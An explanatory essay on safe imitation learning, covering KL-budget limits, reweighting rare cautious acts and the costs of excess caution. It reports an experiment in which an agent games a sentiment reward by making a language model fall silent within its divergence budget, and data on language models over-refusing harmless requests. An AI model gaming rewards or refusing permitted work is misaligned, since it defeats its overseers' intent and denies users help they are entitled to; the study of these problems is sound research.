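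Total variation would be a worse measure for the limit than KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent maximises reward within a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are reward-maximising ones, even when the reference is the demonstrator herself. Moving 1% of the probability uses the same amount of the limit whichever action receives it, so the agent moves it to the action with the highest reward, even if she would never perform it. A finite KL divergence from the true demonstrator at least gives zero probability to acts she would never perform. An additive bound can therefore be adequate for an agent that only imitates, but fail once designers add a reward.

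### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference policy. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens, which are short pieces of text.

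They first tried the usual method, a fixed KL penalty on every token, but could not find a penalty size that worked. Once the agent discovered a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and when the penalty was large enough to prevent this, the agent learned nothing. They therefore built a policy with a hard KL budget for the whole conversation, set at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. They analysed three runs at each budget, after discarding a fourth 10-nat run in which the agent had learned too little.

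With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and many empty replies fit in one conversation. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue, so staying silent used very little of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it could not produce this pattern as reliably, but it used nearly all of its budget trying.

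The next table shows how often GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the teacher's lines from the less heavily optimised policy in each pair.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral over the 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral over the 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent over the 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the budget halved the average allowance per token. Silence became more common with a budget of 20 nats and stayed about as common with 10. The researchers conclude that developers should watch the total divergence over an episode, because the average per token can be small even when one large divergence is followed by a long run of small ones. Similarly, a car that used its whole allowance at one junction would still look faithful on average.

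They also argue that the agent is further from real conversations than from Mixtral. If the agent's divergence from Mixtral is within 10 nats, a pattern it follows in nearly every conversation must have a probability of at least about one in 22,000 under Mixtral, since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, but this is a guess about the training data. The argument also depends on how consistently the agent stays silent. If it did so in only half of its conversations, 10 nats would allow a probability as low as one in two billion.

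The experiment used one base model and one crude reward, and a teacher falling silent is not a catastrophic outcome. Silence is simple in itself, so the result does not confirm the theoretical claim that reward-maximising behaviour is simple because it maximises reward. It supports the other part of the argument, that an agent can use a modest budget to push an imitator into simple behaviour that its demonstrators would rarely show. This gives designers who add a reward or penalty another reason to keep the original demonstrations in the objective, and a reason to test for specific events.

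### A more pessimistic reference

The repair that Cohen and colleagues propose is to use their asking imitator from 2022 as the reference. As long as the true demonstrator is in its top set, its unaided probability for any action, $\nu_\alpha$, is never above hers, so for any policy $\pi$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\nu_\alpha)\ge\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_d).$$

A policy that stays within a budget of 10 nats of the pessimistic reference therefore also stays within 10 nats of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never take an action, the reference gives it zero probability, so a policy with finite divergence from the reference can never take it. The reference gives an action positive probability only when every plausible model does, whereas an ordinary imitator leaves the action possible until it has evidence against it.

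This protects against new acts but not against leaving out protective ones. In the two-model example, the reference gives stopping at a blocked crossing a probability of 0 because one of the models does. The agent therefore cannot stop on its own, however large the penalty for driving blind. It can only drive through or ask the driver, and asking restores her caution only if she is there to answer.

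Nobody has tested this repair, because computing the reference takes too much processing power and researchers have no reliable approximation. An ensemble of models might work as an approximation, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one when catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit a very capable system's performance, which they expect to be decently superhuman at best.

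Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, give up the fidelity guarantee and instead limit the agent's willingness to try new things. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent believes that a reward of $-L$, a very large loss, is also possible. After a long run of good rewards, it expects that an unfamiliar scheme could gain it little and lose it much. If its predicted value falls below a threshold, a safe mentor takes over. They prove that the agent's average shortfall against its best mentor tends to zero, and that its reward-seeking policy never triggers a simple, checkable event before a mentor has.

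That second result addresses the unprecedented events that an agent could exploit under an ordinary KL limit. It restricts which kinds of event the agent can be the first to cause, but not how often the agent can repeat a kind that has already occurred. If a mentor had driven blind through a single crossing, the event "the car drives blind" would already have happened, and the theorem would no longer prevent the agent from driving blind at every hedge.

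## Second dispute: whether extra weight can make up for too few examples

Suppose the driver does something protective at one crossing in a thousand, such as winding down her window to listen for traffic she cannot see. If her crossings are independent, the chance that a record of 1,000 contains no example is

$$(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.37.$$

No weight can restore the act in that case. There is about the same chance that the record contains exactly one example, from which an imitator could hardly tell whether she was responding to a hedge, fog or a noise. Designers would need about 3,000 crossings to reduce the chance of having no examples to 5%. Real records are often worse than these figures suggest because crossings are not independent, and a thousand recorded in one dry week would include none on ice.

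Supporters of weighting can reply that the driver's stops are not missing. The record contains 23 of them, and the trouble is only that they make up a small share of it. A weight does correct the share, but at a cost in precision, which statisticians measure by the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

This is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give an average with the same random error. With weight 10 on the 23 stops and weight 1 on the other 977 records, it is $1{,}207^2/3{,}277$, or about 445. With weight 100 on the stops, it is about 46. As the weight grows further, it approaches 23, because the average then depends almost entirely on the stops.

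Weighting adds no information about the blocked crossings. If all 20 blocked-crossing records get weight 10, they influence training ten times as much, but their effective sample size is still 20.

### Ten robot tasks with unequal data

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Majority*, tested whether extra weight helps when examples are this scarce. They chose ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate or a wine bottle on a rack. The most common task had 46 demonstrations and the rarest had 5. They used these to fine-tune MiniVLA, a small pretrained policy that chooses actions from camera images and a written instruction. To favour the rare tasks, they drew demonstrations of task $j$ with probability

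$$p_j=\frac{n_j^{\,q}}{\sum_i n_i^{\,q}},$$

where $n_j$ is the number of demonstrations of that task. Setting $q=1$ keeps the original proportions, and smaller values favour rare tasks. At $q=0.25$, each demonstration of the rarest task counts about 5.3 times as much as one of the most common task. Because the instruction is part of the policy's input, this is a state weight, which leaves an ideal learner's target unchanged.

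| Sampling | Average success over ten tasks |
|---|---|
| Original proportions | 26.5% |
| $q=0.75$ | 25.1% |
| $q=0.50$ | 25.1% |
| $q=0.25$ | 27.1% |

Differences this small could easily be chance. Zhu and colleagues say resampling failed because it repeats the same demonstrations without adding variety. However, even the strongest setting tested still favoured the common tasks, and averaging over all ten tasks could hide a gain on the rare ones.

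To find what the scarcity had damaged, they compared this policy with one trained on a full dataset of 38 to 47 demonstrations per task. On the seven rarest tasks, average success was 43% with the full data and 15% with the unequal data. The arm failed to reach the object in 13% of trials with the full data and 44% with the unequal data. When it did reach the object, the later steps failed 51% of the time with the full data and 73% with the unequal data.

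Zhu and colleagues averaged the per-task ratios and report that scarce data made failure about 4 times as likely during the approach and 1.6 times as likely afterwards. They conclude that scarce data mainly harms spatial reasoning, the policy's ability to judge where an object is relative to the arm. However, the second ratio had less room to grow, because half of those trials failed even with full data.

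Their remedy creates new examples of the arm moving towards objects from rare tasks. It takes this movement from successful demonstrations of common tasks and replaces the object with one from a rare task. Each new example has the instruction "approach" followed by the object's name, and the method adds a matching first step to the original instructions. Average success rose from 26.5% to 36.1%. Neither change helped much alone, with success at 26.9% for the new examples and 26.0% for the reworded instructions. Six new demonstrations per task worked best. Nine gave only 32.0%, perhaps because too many examples ended before the task was finished. On a real arm with six tasks and between 4 and 20 demonstrations of each, the method raised success from 39.1% to 54.1%.

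The robot's rare examples were tasks rather than cautious acts, which matters in two ways. First, the robot had to learn unfamiliar movements, while a car imitating a driver who seldom stops at hedges still gets plenty of practice at stopping, because she brakes at lights and in queues. Second, the robot receives an instruction naming its task, while the car has to recognise from what it sees that a hedge calls for caution. The finding about movement therefore applies only weakly to the car, but the broader point that repeating a few views does not teach a policy to interpret new ones probably still applies.

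### Falling back on common actions

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies*, examined what a policy does when it cannot interpret the scene well. They placed one object on each side of a container and provided up to 20 times as many demonstrations of moving one as of moving the other. When told to move the less-demonstrated object, the policy started towards the other one more often as the imbalance grew. Hiding the relevant parts of the image strengthened this tendency, and swapping the objects' roles reversed its direction.

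In the data used to train a policy to imitate a driver, the most common action at a crossing is to drive on. If the policy falls back on that action when rain or glare makes a hedge hard to see, it becomes less cautious when it should become more cautious. Giving stops extra weight might weaken this habit. But Chen and colleagues created the imbalance by removing demonstrations of the rare task, which reduced both their share of the data and their number. Their test therefore does not separate the effects of these two changes, only the first of which weights can correct.

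Their training method makes the policy depend more on what it sees. It first finds the parts of the image that receive the most attention both from the instruction and from the action prediction, and hides the top 10%. The policy then makes one prediction from the intact image, $z^+$, and another from the masked image, $z^-$. The method trains both predictions, and also trains the combination

$$z^{\text{effect}}=z^+-0.3\,z^-$$

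to match the demonstrated action. Subtracting the masked prediction reduces the contribution of actions that the policy would choose without the evidence. The weight on this last part of the loss rises from 0 for the most common task to 1 for the rarest, so the method does use extra weight, but on an objective that rewards using the evidence.

On the same ten tasks, the method raised MiniVLA's average success from 40.8% to 53.0% without new demonstrations. A second policy's average reportedly rose from 40.3% to 47.2%, though the results table labels those figures "synthetic" without explaining the term. The recorded training time nearly doubled, but the finished policy runs no slower. On the rarest task, which had 5 demonstrations, MiniVLA's success rose only from 0% to 2.4%, compared with 26.2% for the policy trained on full data.

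Another of their tests is closer to the hedge. The instruction and target object stayed the same while the surrounding objects varied. The rarest scene had 5 demonstrations and the most common had 50. Average success rose only from 34.7% to 37.6% in simulation and from 28.5% to 34.3% on a real robot.

### Weights that fade during training

Weights can also fail when the record contains enough examples. The earlier formula for weighted behaviour cloning describes an ideal learner with ample data. Weights matter mainly when reducing the error on one example increases the error on another, but a large neural network can often fit every training example.

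Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, showed this with networks that distinguished cats from dogs. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data, Byrd and Lipton found no clear relationship between the two. The weights still had little effect when the researchers deliberately mislabelled 5% of the training images.

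That last result matters for imitation because, if a driver goes through 2 of 20 blind crossings without stopping, those 2 examples are much like a few mislabelled images in a network's training data. Since no two hedges look exactly alike, a large network can memorise the 2 crossings where she didn't stop. A weight of 10 on her stops would raise the ideal learner's stopping rate from 90% to 98.9%, but it may not do so for such a network.

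The reason lies in the shape of the usual loss. Let the margin $m$ be the amount by which the network's score for the correct answer exceeds its score for the wrong one. Once an example fits well, its log loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and with weight $w$ it becomes

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}.$$

A weight of 10 therefore acts like reducing the margin by 2.3. That matters when the margin is 3 but hardly at all when it is 100, and training can keep raising the margins indefinitely. For a linear classifier, the boundary between the classes ends up where the gap between them is widest. Only the examples nearest the boundary determine its final position, so counting one of them ten times does not change where it ends up.

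Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that in this linear case weights change only how fast training approaches the final boundary. The error shrinks slowly, in proportion to $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps, so weights can matter for a long time in practice. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of extreme weights on a language model took over 100 passes to settle, while developers would typically fine-tune such a model for 3 or 4.

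Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved a similar result for squared loss and very wide networks in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. The result also covers example weights that change during training, as long as they settle at positive values. Regularisation, which discourages large parameter values, restores the effect of reweighting only if it is strong enough to make the network fit its training data noticeably worse.

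There is a reply to this pessimism. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blame the exponential form of the loss and replace it with one that falls as $1/m^\alpha$. A weight then gives

$$\frac{w}{m^\alpha}=\frac{1}{\left(m/w^{1/\alpha}\right)^\alpha},$$

which is equivalent to dividing the margin by a fixed factor, however large the margin becomes. With weights, this loss gave up to 9% higher test accuracy than the usual one. The right weight can be surprisingly large. In the setting they analyse, an imbalance of 10 to 1 calls for a weight of around 1,000. Stopping training early also improved results with both losses.

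Early stopping also helps because heavy weights can make a network memorise the few examples that carry them. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned pretrained models on image and text datasets in which some groups were rare. When they balanced the classes with weights or repeated sampling on the two most imbalanced datasets, accuracy on the worst-served group collapsed during long training and ended up no better than without balancing. They attribute this to overfitting. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports the same collapse when the weights balanced the groups rather than the classes.

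Discarding common examples avoids much of this, because it changes which examples the network has to fit. According to *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), the benefit lasts through long training without regularisation. But balancing the driver's record this way would keep 23 stops and 23 drive-throughs and discard the other 954 examples, including any rare cautious ones, such as slowing for a cyclist. LaBonte and colleagues saw the same problem in a dataset where the larger class contained a small group. On two of their three imbalanced datasets, discarding only some of the common data and resampling the rest did better than either method alone.

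### Collecting or synthesising examples

The robot experiments allow a rough comparison of weighting, synthetic examples and real examples. Both teams used MiniVLA and the same ten tasks, with 154 demonstrations in the unequal dataset and 435 in the full one. The table gives average success.

| Training | Zhu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal data | 26.5% | 40.8% |
| Unequal data, best resampling | 27.1% | not tested |
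| Unequal data plus synthetic approaches | 36.1% | 44.8% |
| Unequal data, evidence-guided training | not tested | 53.0% |
| Full data | 52.1% | 57.2% |

Real demonstrations helped most in both sets of tests. The synthetic approaches gained 9.6 points when their inventors tested them and 4.0 when Chen and colleagues did. The two teams' results for the same unequal data also differ by 14 points, so small differences between methods are not very reliable.

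Designers can collect more of only the rare examples. At the driver's usual rate, recording another 180 blocked crossings would take about 9,000 crossings, but she could drive to 180 junctions with hedges instead. The 200 blocked crossings would then have as much influence as the original 20 with a weight of 10 each, but they would include 200 different views instead of 20. The random error in her estimated stopping rate at blocked crossings would fall from about 7 percentage points to 2.

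They should choose new recordings by situation, ask her to drive as she normally would, and keep every recording, whether or not she stops. Keeping only the recordings in which she stopped would have the same effect as an action weight.

Targeted collection can also find acts that random recording misses. Suppose she winds down her window at half of all foggy junctions, and one junction in 500 is foggy. A thousand junctions recorded at random have a 37% chance of containing no example, while ten foggy ones have about a 0.1% chance. But the designers have to suspect that fog matters. If they don't know which situation prompts the act, they can only record more of everything, or let the imitator request help when its predictions are uncertain.

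Synthetic examples are most attractive for situations that are too dangerous to stage, such as a child running into the road. But an edited recording is useful only if the demonstrator's action would still be right in the edited scene. The method of Zhu and colleagues can reuse a recorded movement towards a bowl when the bowl is replaced with a bottle, because reaching either object in the same place takes much the same motion. Similarly, designers could replace the hedge in a recorded stop with a parked van. If they instead added a hedge to a recording of a clear crossing, the recording would show the driver continuing through the crossing when she couldn't see whether it was safe. The designers would have to add the stop themselves, so the imitator would learn the designers' judgement instead of the driver's.

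### Where extra weight should still help

Weighting should work best when an act makes up a small share of the record but still appears many times. A million of the driver's crossings would contain about 18,000 stops at blocked views, covering many kinds of hedge, van and weather. Giving every stop a weight of 10 would reduce the effective sample size to about 445,000, which is still ample.

The learner must also be unable to fit all the training data, or must stop training before it does. Weights keep their effect in small models, in strongly regularised ones and in short training runs. Xu and colleagues show that weights also keep their effect in linear models when the classes overlap, because the model must then make some errors and the weights determine which. The keyframe experiments with the car's speed withheld probably met this condition, since the weighted policy's lower training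 error means that ordinary training had not fully fitted the data.

Designers can check for fading by training the same model with several weights and comparing how often it stops at blocked crossings it has not seen. If the stopping rate barely changes, they can stop training earlier, change the loss or collect more recordings. A larger record can still miss behaviours that are rare enough, though. A million independent crossings have a 0.37 chance of containing no example of something the driver does at one crossing in a million.

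## Third dispute: which behaviours are protective, and what excess caution costs

Weights and new recordings help only once the designers have decided what to protect. They must choose which acts or situations to weight, or which acts or harms to penalise or constrain. General abstention doesn't require this choice, because the imitator hands over any decision on which its models disagree, whether or not it involves caution. The driver may be unable to list her own protective habits, so researchers have looked for ways to infer them.

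### Carefulness as a signal

People take more care when more is at stake. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, use this to improve inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a demonstrator's behaviour. Many reward functions usually explain the same behaviour. For example, a walker may take the same path to avoid a ditch as to avoid a cliff, so the path alone doesn't show whether a fall would be fatal.

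The experiment uses a grid of 24 squares with a cliff along one edge and a goal at the end of the cliff. Falling off ends the game with a very large penalty. For each move, the player chooses a level of carefulness $c$. The move goes as intended with probability $1-2^{-c}$ and otherwise goes in a random direction, and it carries a penalty proportional to $c$.

A short calculation shows why this choice is informative. Let $k$ be the price of one more level and $L$ the expected loss from a slip. Going from level $c-1$ to level $c$ lowers the chance of a slip by $2^{-c}$, which is worth the price only if $2^{-c}L\ge k$. A sensible player who settles on level $c$ therefore reveals that

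$$k\,2^c\le L\le k\,2^{c+1}.$$

If each level costs 1, a player who chooses level 3 expects to lose between 8 and 16 from a slip, and one who chooses level 10 expects to lose between 1,024 and 2,048.

Hanslope and Aitchison first tried a method without carefulness on 10,000 computer-generated runs. It located the cliff and the goal but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling. With 14 levels of carefulness, 100 runs by an optimal computer player were enough to recover how severe the penalty was. One of the researchers then played 10 games, holding a key down for longer to take more care. The rewards inferred from those games were noisy but also reflected how bad the fall was.

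This is a very small study, and its only human player knew both the game and the hypothesis. The comparison method also used a different estimation procedure and moves that always went as intended. The game recorded carefulness as a number, which is not available in real driving. Hanslope and Aitchison suggest using speed as a proxy in future work. Whether a driver stops at a hedge is less informative than her speed, because stopping is all or nothing. If stopping takes 5 seconds and removes a one in 100 chance of a collision, it shows only that she would give up at least 500 seconds to avoid a collision. How much she slows and how long she looks would reveal more, although she might also slow down because she is lost.

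### Limits that several demonstrators share

Another approach is to compare people with different goals. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of drivers who take different routes but all keep their distance from other cars. For each demonstrator, the method computes the average total of each feature in a list, such as time spent close to another car. It then accepts any policy whose average totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals. If every demonstrator stays within a limit on some weighted sum of the features, so does every accepted policy. The method therefore doesn't need to know the drivers' goals or the limits.

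They also prove that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can fail at this task. The best policy under a constraint sometimes has to choose actions at random, whereas the best policy for a reward alone can always be deterministic. An inferred reward can therefore make an unsafe policy optimal.

To keep its guarantee, the method can reject policies that are more careful than any demonstrator. Suppose the only feature is the number of blind drive-throughs per 100 blocked crossings, and the two recorded drivers have 10 and 4. The method accepts policies with between 4 and 10, so it rejects a car that always stops, because neither driver has demonstrated that stopping every time is safe. Lindner and colleagues prove that accepting any further policy would require extra assumptions. For the same reason, the method preserves habits that all the demonstrators share, protective or not. Designers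 still have to choose the features, and if they leave out whether the view is blocked, the method can't learn a limit that applies only at hedges.

### How much a small mistake would matter

Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, look at consequences instead. They call a situation critical if a small error there could ruin the task. To find such situations, they freeze a cloned policy and train an adversary that adds a small disturbance $\delta$ to each action to make the task fail. A second model, $Q$, learns to predict the outcome, with higher values for worse ones. If the demonstrator took action $a$ in situation $s$, the criticality of $s$ is

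$$C(s)=\max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon}Q(s,a+\delta)-Q(s,a),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest disturbance allowed. In a demonstration of hammering, the score peaked while the gripper was lining up with the handle, just before it touched anything.

The scores were turned into training weights, and this method was compared with other ways of choosing weights. The table gives success rates over 100 simulated runs.

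| Situations given more weight | Stack cubes | Turn tap | Insert peg | Hammer nail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 39% | 26% | 61% | 48.5% |
| Gripper close to the object | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Small movements | 41% | 21% | 5% | 69% | 34.0% |
| Value varies widely across all actions | 77% | 44.6% | 10% | 65% | 49.2% |
| High criticality | 91% | 47% | 25% | 83% | 61.5% |

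Plausible rules of thumb did much worse than no weights. The criticality weights did not help with the peg, apparently because the original policy was already accurate at the critical moments. Training on only a quarter of the data, chosen by criticality, averaged 54.0%, compared with 47.0% for a random quarter.

On a real robot arm, the weights raised the number of successes in 25 trials from 14 to 19 for stacking cubes and from 14 to 22 for hanging a roll of tape on a hook. The first gain could be due to chance. The adversary needed 50 practice runs on the arm for one task and 150 for the other. Ciftci and colleagues acknowledge that such runs may be difficult where failures are costly, because the adversary is meant to cause them.

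Criticality is a good guide to where a robot must be precise, but it could easily miss the stop at the hedge. A slight change in pedal pressure won't make the car drive on without stopping, so the adversary may never test what happens if it does. Even if the adversary tested this, the hedge would score at most about 0.01, because driving on without looking lowers the chance of a safe crossing by only one in 100. A badly aligned gripper could score close to 1, since it can turn near-certain success into near-certain failure. Designers could give a collision far more weight than a dropped hammer, but they would have to decide how much more, and carefulness signals might help them do so.

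### Habits, mistakes and changed circumstances

The driver stopped at five clear crossings. She may have seen a cyclist at one and been checking her map at another, but the record looks the same in both cases. An action weight on stops increases the influence of both kinds of stop, which is why the weighted imitator made so many unnecessary stops.

Designers can test whether an act is protective by leaving it out in a simulator. If driving past a view-blocking hedge without stopping causes a collision once in 100 times, they need about 300 simulated runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision. Running that many is easy, but the test can reveal protection only against hazards the simulator includes. If no simulated car ever comes out from behind a hedge, stopping there will appear to have no benefit.

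Whether an act is protective also depends on the circumstances. Stopping is sensible before a railway crossing but dangerous on the tracks. Similarly, a penalty on hard braking discourages braking even in emergencies. The designers therefore need to specify when an act should be preserved, such as stopping when the view is blocked and there is room to wait. The more precisely they describe those circumstances, the fewer matching examples the record contains.

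### Refusals by language models

Excess caution is easiest to measure in language models, because researchers can ask a model harmful and harmless questions and count its refusals. Refusal is the protective act here, and developers often teach it by adding demonstrations to the training data. Like an action weight, this raises the share of refusals in the training data, but it also adds new examples.

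*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) added between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions, paired with safe answers, to a training set of 20,000 ordinary instructions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without these additions gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially without lowering general ability.

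Bianchi and colleagues also asked their models 50 harmless questions from an early version of XSTest, which uses questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill weeds. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples was overly cautious on more than half of them. They suspected that the training data contained too few harmless questions of this kind.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, traced part of the problem to the wording of the safety answers, which typically open with a stock refusal and then give a reason. They trained models on 1,024 ordinary instructions plus safety examples containing the refusal, the reason or both. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, with two tests of each kind.

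| Safety answers in the training data | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| 256 with refusal and reason | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% |
| 256 with refusal only | 3%, 2% | 48%, 44% |
| 256 with reason only | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% |
| 2,048 with refusal and reason | 0%, 1% | 35%, 33% |
| 2,048 with refusal only | 1%, 0% | 16%, 20% |
| 2,048 with reason only | 2%, 0% | 70%, 62% |

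With bare refusals, eight times as many examples reduced harmful answers by 2 percentage points and answers to harmless requests by 24 to 32 points. With reasons alone, the larger set had almost no effect on answers to harmless requests in this model, but reduced them by 7 to 18 points in the three other models of similar size. A harmless request counted as refused if the answer contained any disclaimer, so the figures probably understate how useful these models were.

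A fixed opening seems to encourage the model to react to individual words. When Kim and Kim added a refusal only to training answers for requests containing "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless "shoot" requests, down from 88%. Even starting every reason with "Thank you for asking!" lowered the share of harmless requests answered to 44% and 46%. Reasons that named the requested action worked better than vague ones. A stock refusal is like a video of the driver stopping, filmed by a camera that can't see the hedge. The learner sees the cautious act but gets little help in working out the reason for it.

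Kim and Kim describe safety as comparable with and without the refusals. That seems right on tests designed to trick the models, where Llama gave harmful answers 20% of the time with reasons alone and 21% with both reasons and refusals. But on one test of direct requests, removing the refusals from the 256 examples raised harmful answers from 2% to 6%. For a serious harm, that threefold increase matters more than the small difference in percentage points.

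Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 models with public weights and found a correlation of only −0.03 between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of harmful ones, while Airavata-7B did worse on both, with 40.7% and 11.7%. The near-zero correlation does not rule out a trade-off within each model. A model that distinguishes the two kinds of request poorly will do badly on both measures, so differences in skill between models can hide the trade-off. With 21 models, the data are also compatible with a moderate correlation in either direction.

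Results for the newest commercial models are mixed. Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 5 model had a high rate of harmless responses and one of the lowest rates of unnecessary refusal of any recent model. On coding tasks related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the opposite change. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests, but it handled single harmful requests badly somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. These results, all from the company's own tests, suggest that better models can improve on both measures, although a change in training can still improve one at the expense of the other.

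### Needless stops and overloaded supervisors

Too much caution can make a car useless. The imitator in Wen and colleagues' tests avoided collisions by barely moving. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 tested the cautious policy of Waymo's driverless taxis on real roads. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reports that the taxis stopped mid-ride across the city, and that videos showed several standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo had programmed them to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops and sometimes to ask a person for confirmation first. A team of remote "fleet response" agents answers these requests, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

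According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some of the delays added to the congestion, though Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the outage itself. The company had introduced the requests as a precaution during early deployment, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

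In a simple queue model, the same rule can work in a small outage and fail in a large one. Suppose one agent takes an average of 30 seconds per request, and both arrivals and handling times are random. At one request a minute, cars get an answer after an average of one minute. That average rises to 5 minutes at 1.8 requests a minute and 10 minutes at 1.9. Above two a minute, the backlog keeps growing while requests keep arriving that fast. Limiting each car's average request rate doesn't prevent this if one event makes the whole fleet uncertain at once.

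Stanford CIS, an internet law and policy centre, points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have had to move particular cars first. That is hard for a system that treats each car's request separately.

### Unequal harms

Designers who accept false alarms argue that a collision is far worse than a wasted stop. If a stop costs $k$, prevents a collision that would cost $L$, and the chance of that collision is $p$, stopping is worthwhile whenever

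$$p>\frac{k}{L}.$$

When $L$ is very large, even a small chance of a collision justifies stopping, and most stops will turn out to be unnecessary. The imitator with weight 10 on every stop makes about 2,400 extra stops for each collision it avoids. At 5 seconds each, these stops add a little over three hours of delay, which seems reasonable for avoiding a serious crash.

Anthropic openly makes a similar choice. Because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than earlier models, the company set a wider safety margin on the classifiers that block dangerous requests, and accepts that they will also block some harmless ones. It has still reduced these false alarms since launching Fable 5.

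Critics of excess caution can reply that this calculation leaves out the harm that caution causes. If more than one in 2,400 of the extra stops led to a rear-end collision, the weighted car would cause more collisions than it prevented. Excess caution can also affect some groups more than others. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its overall rate of 8.6% on the same test. An earlier Llama model refused to respond to a statement of pride in being Jewish.

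Users may also switch off a safeguard that annoys them. If a safeguard prevents 90% of accidents but a fifth of users disable it, it prevents 72% overall, assuming those users face average risks. A less intrusive safeguard that prevents 80% and stays on would do better. Direct evidence of how often people disable safeguards would help to settle this. The Waymo case is only a related example, because it was the company that relaxed a precaution. After the outage, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. If the information is reliable, the cars can make fewer requests and still treat dark junctions as four-way stops.
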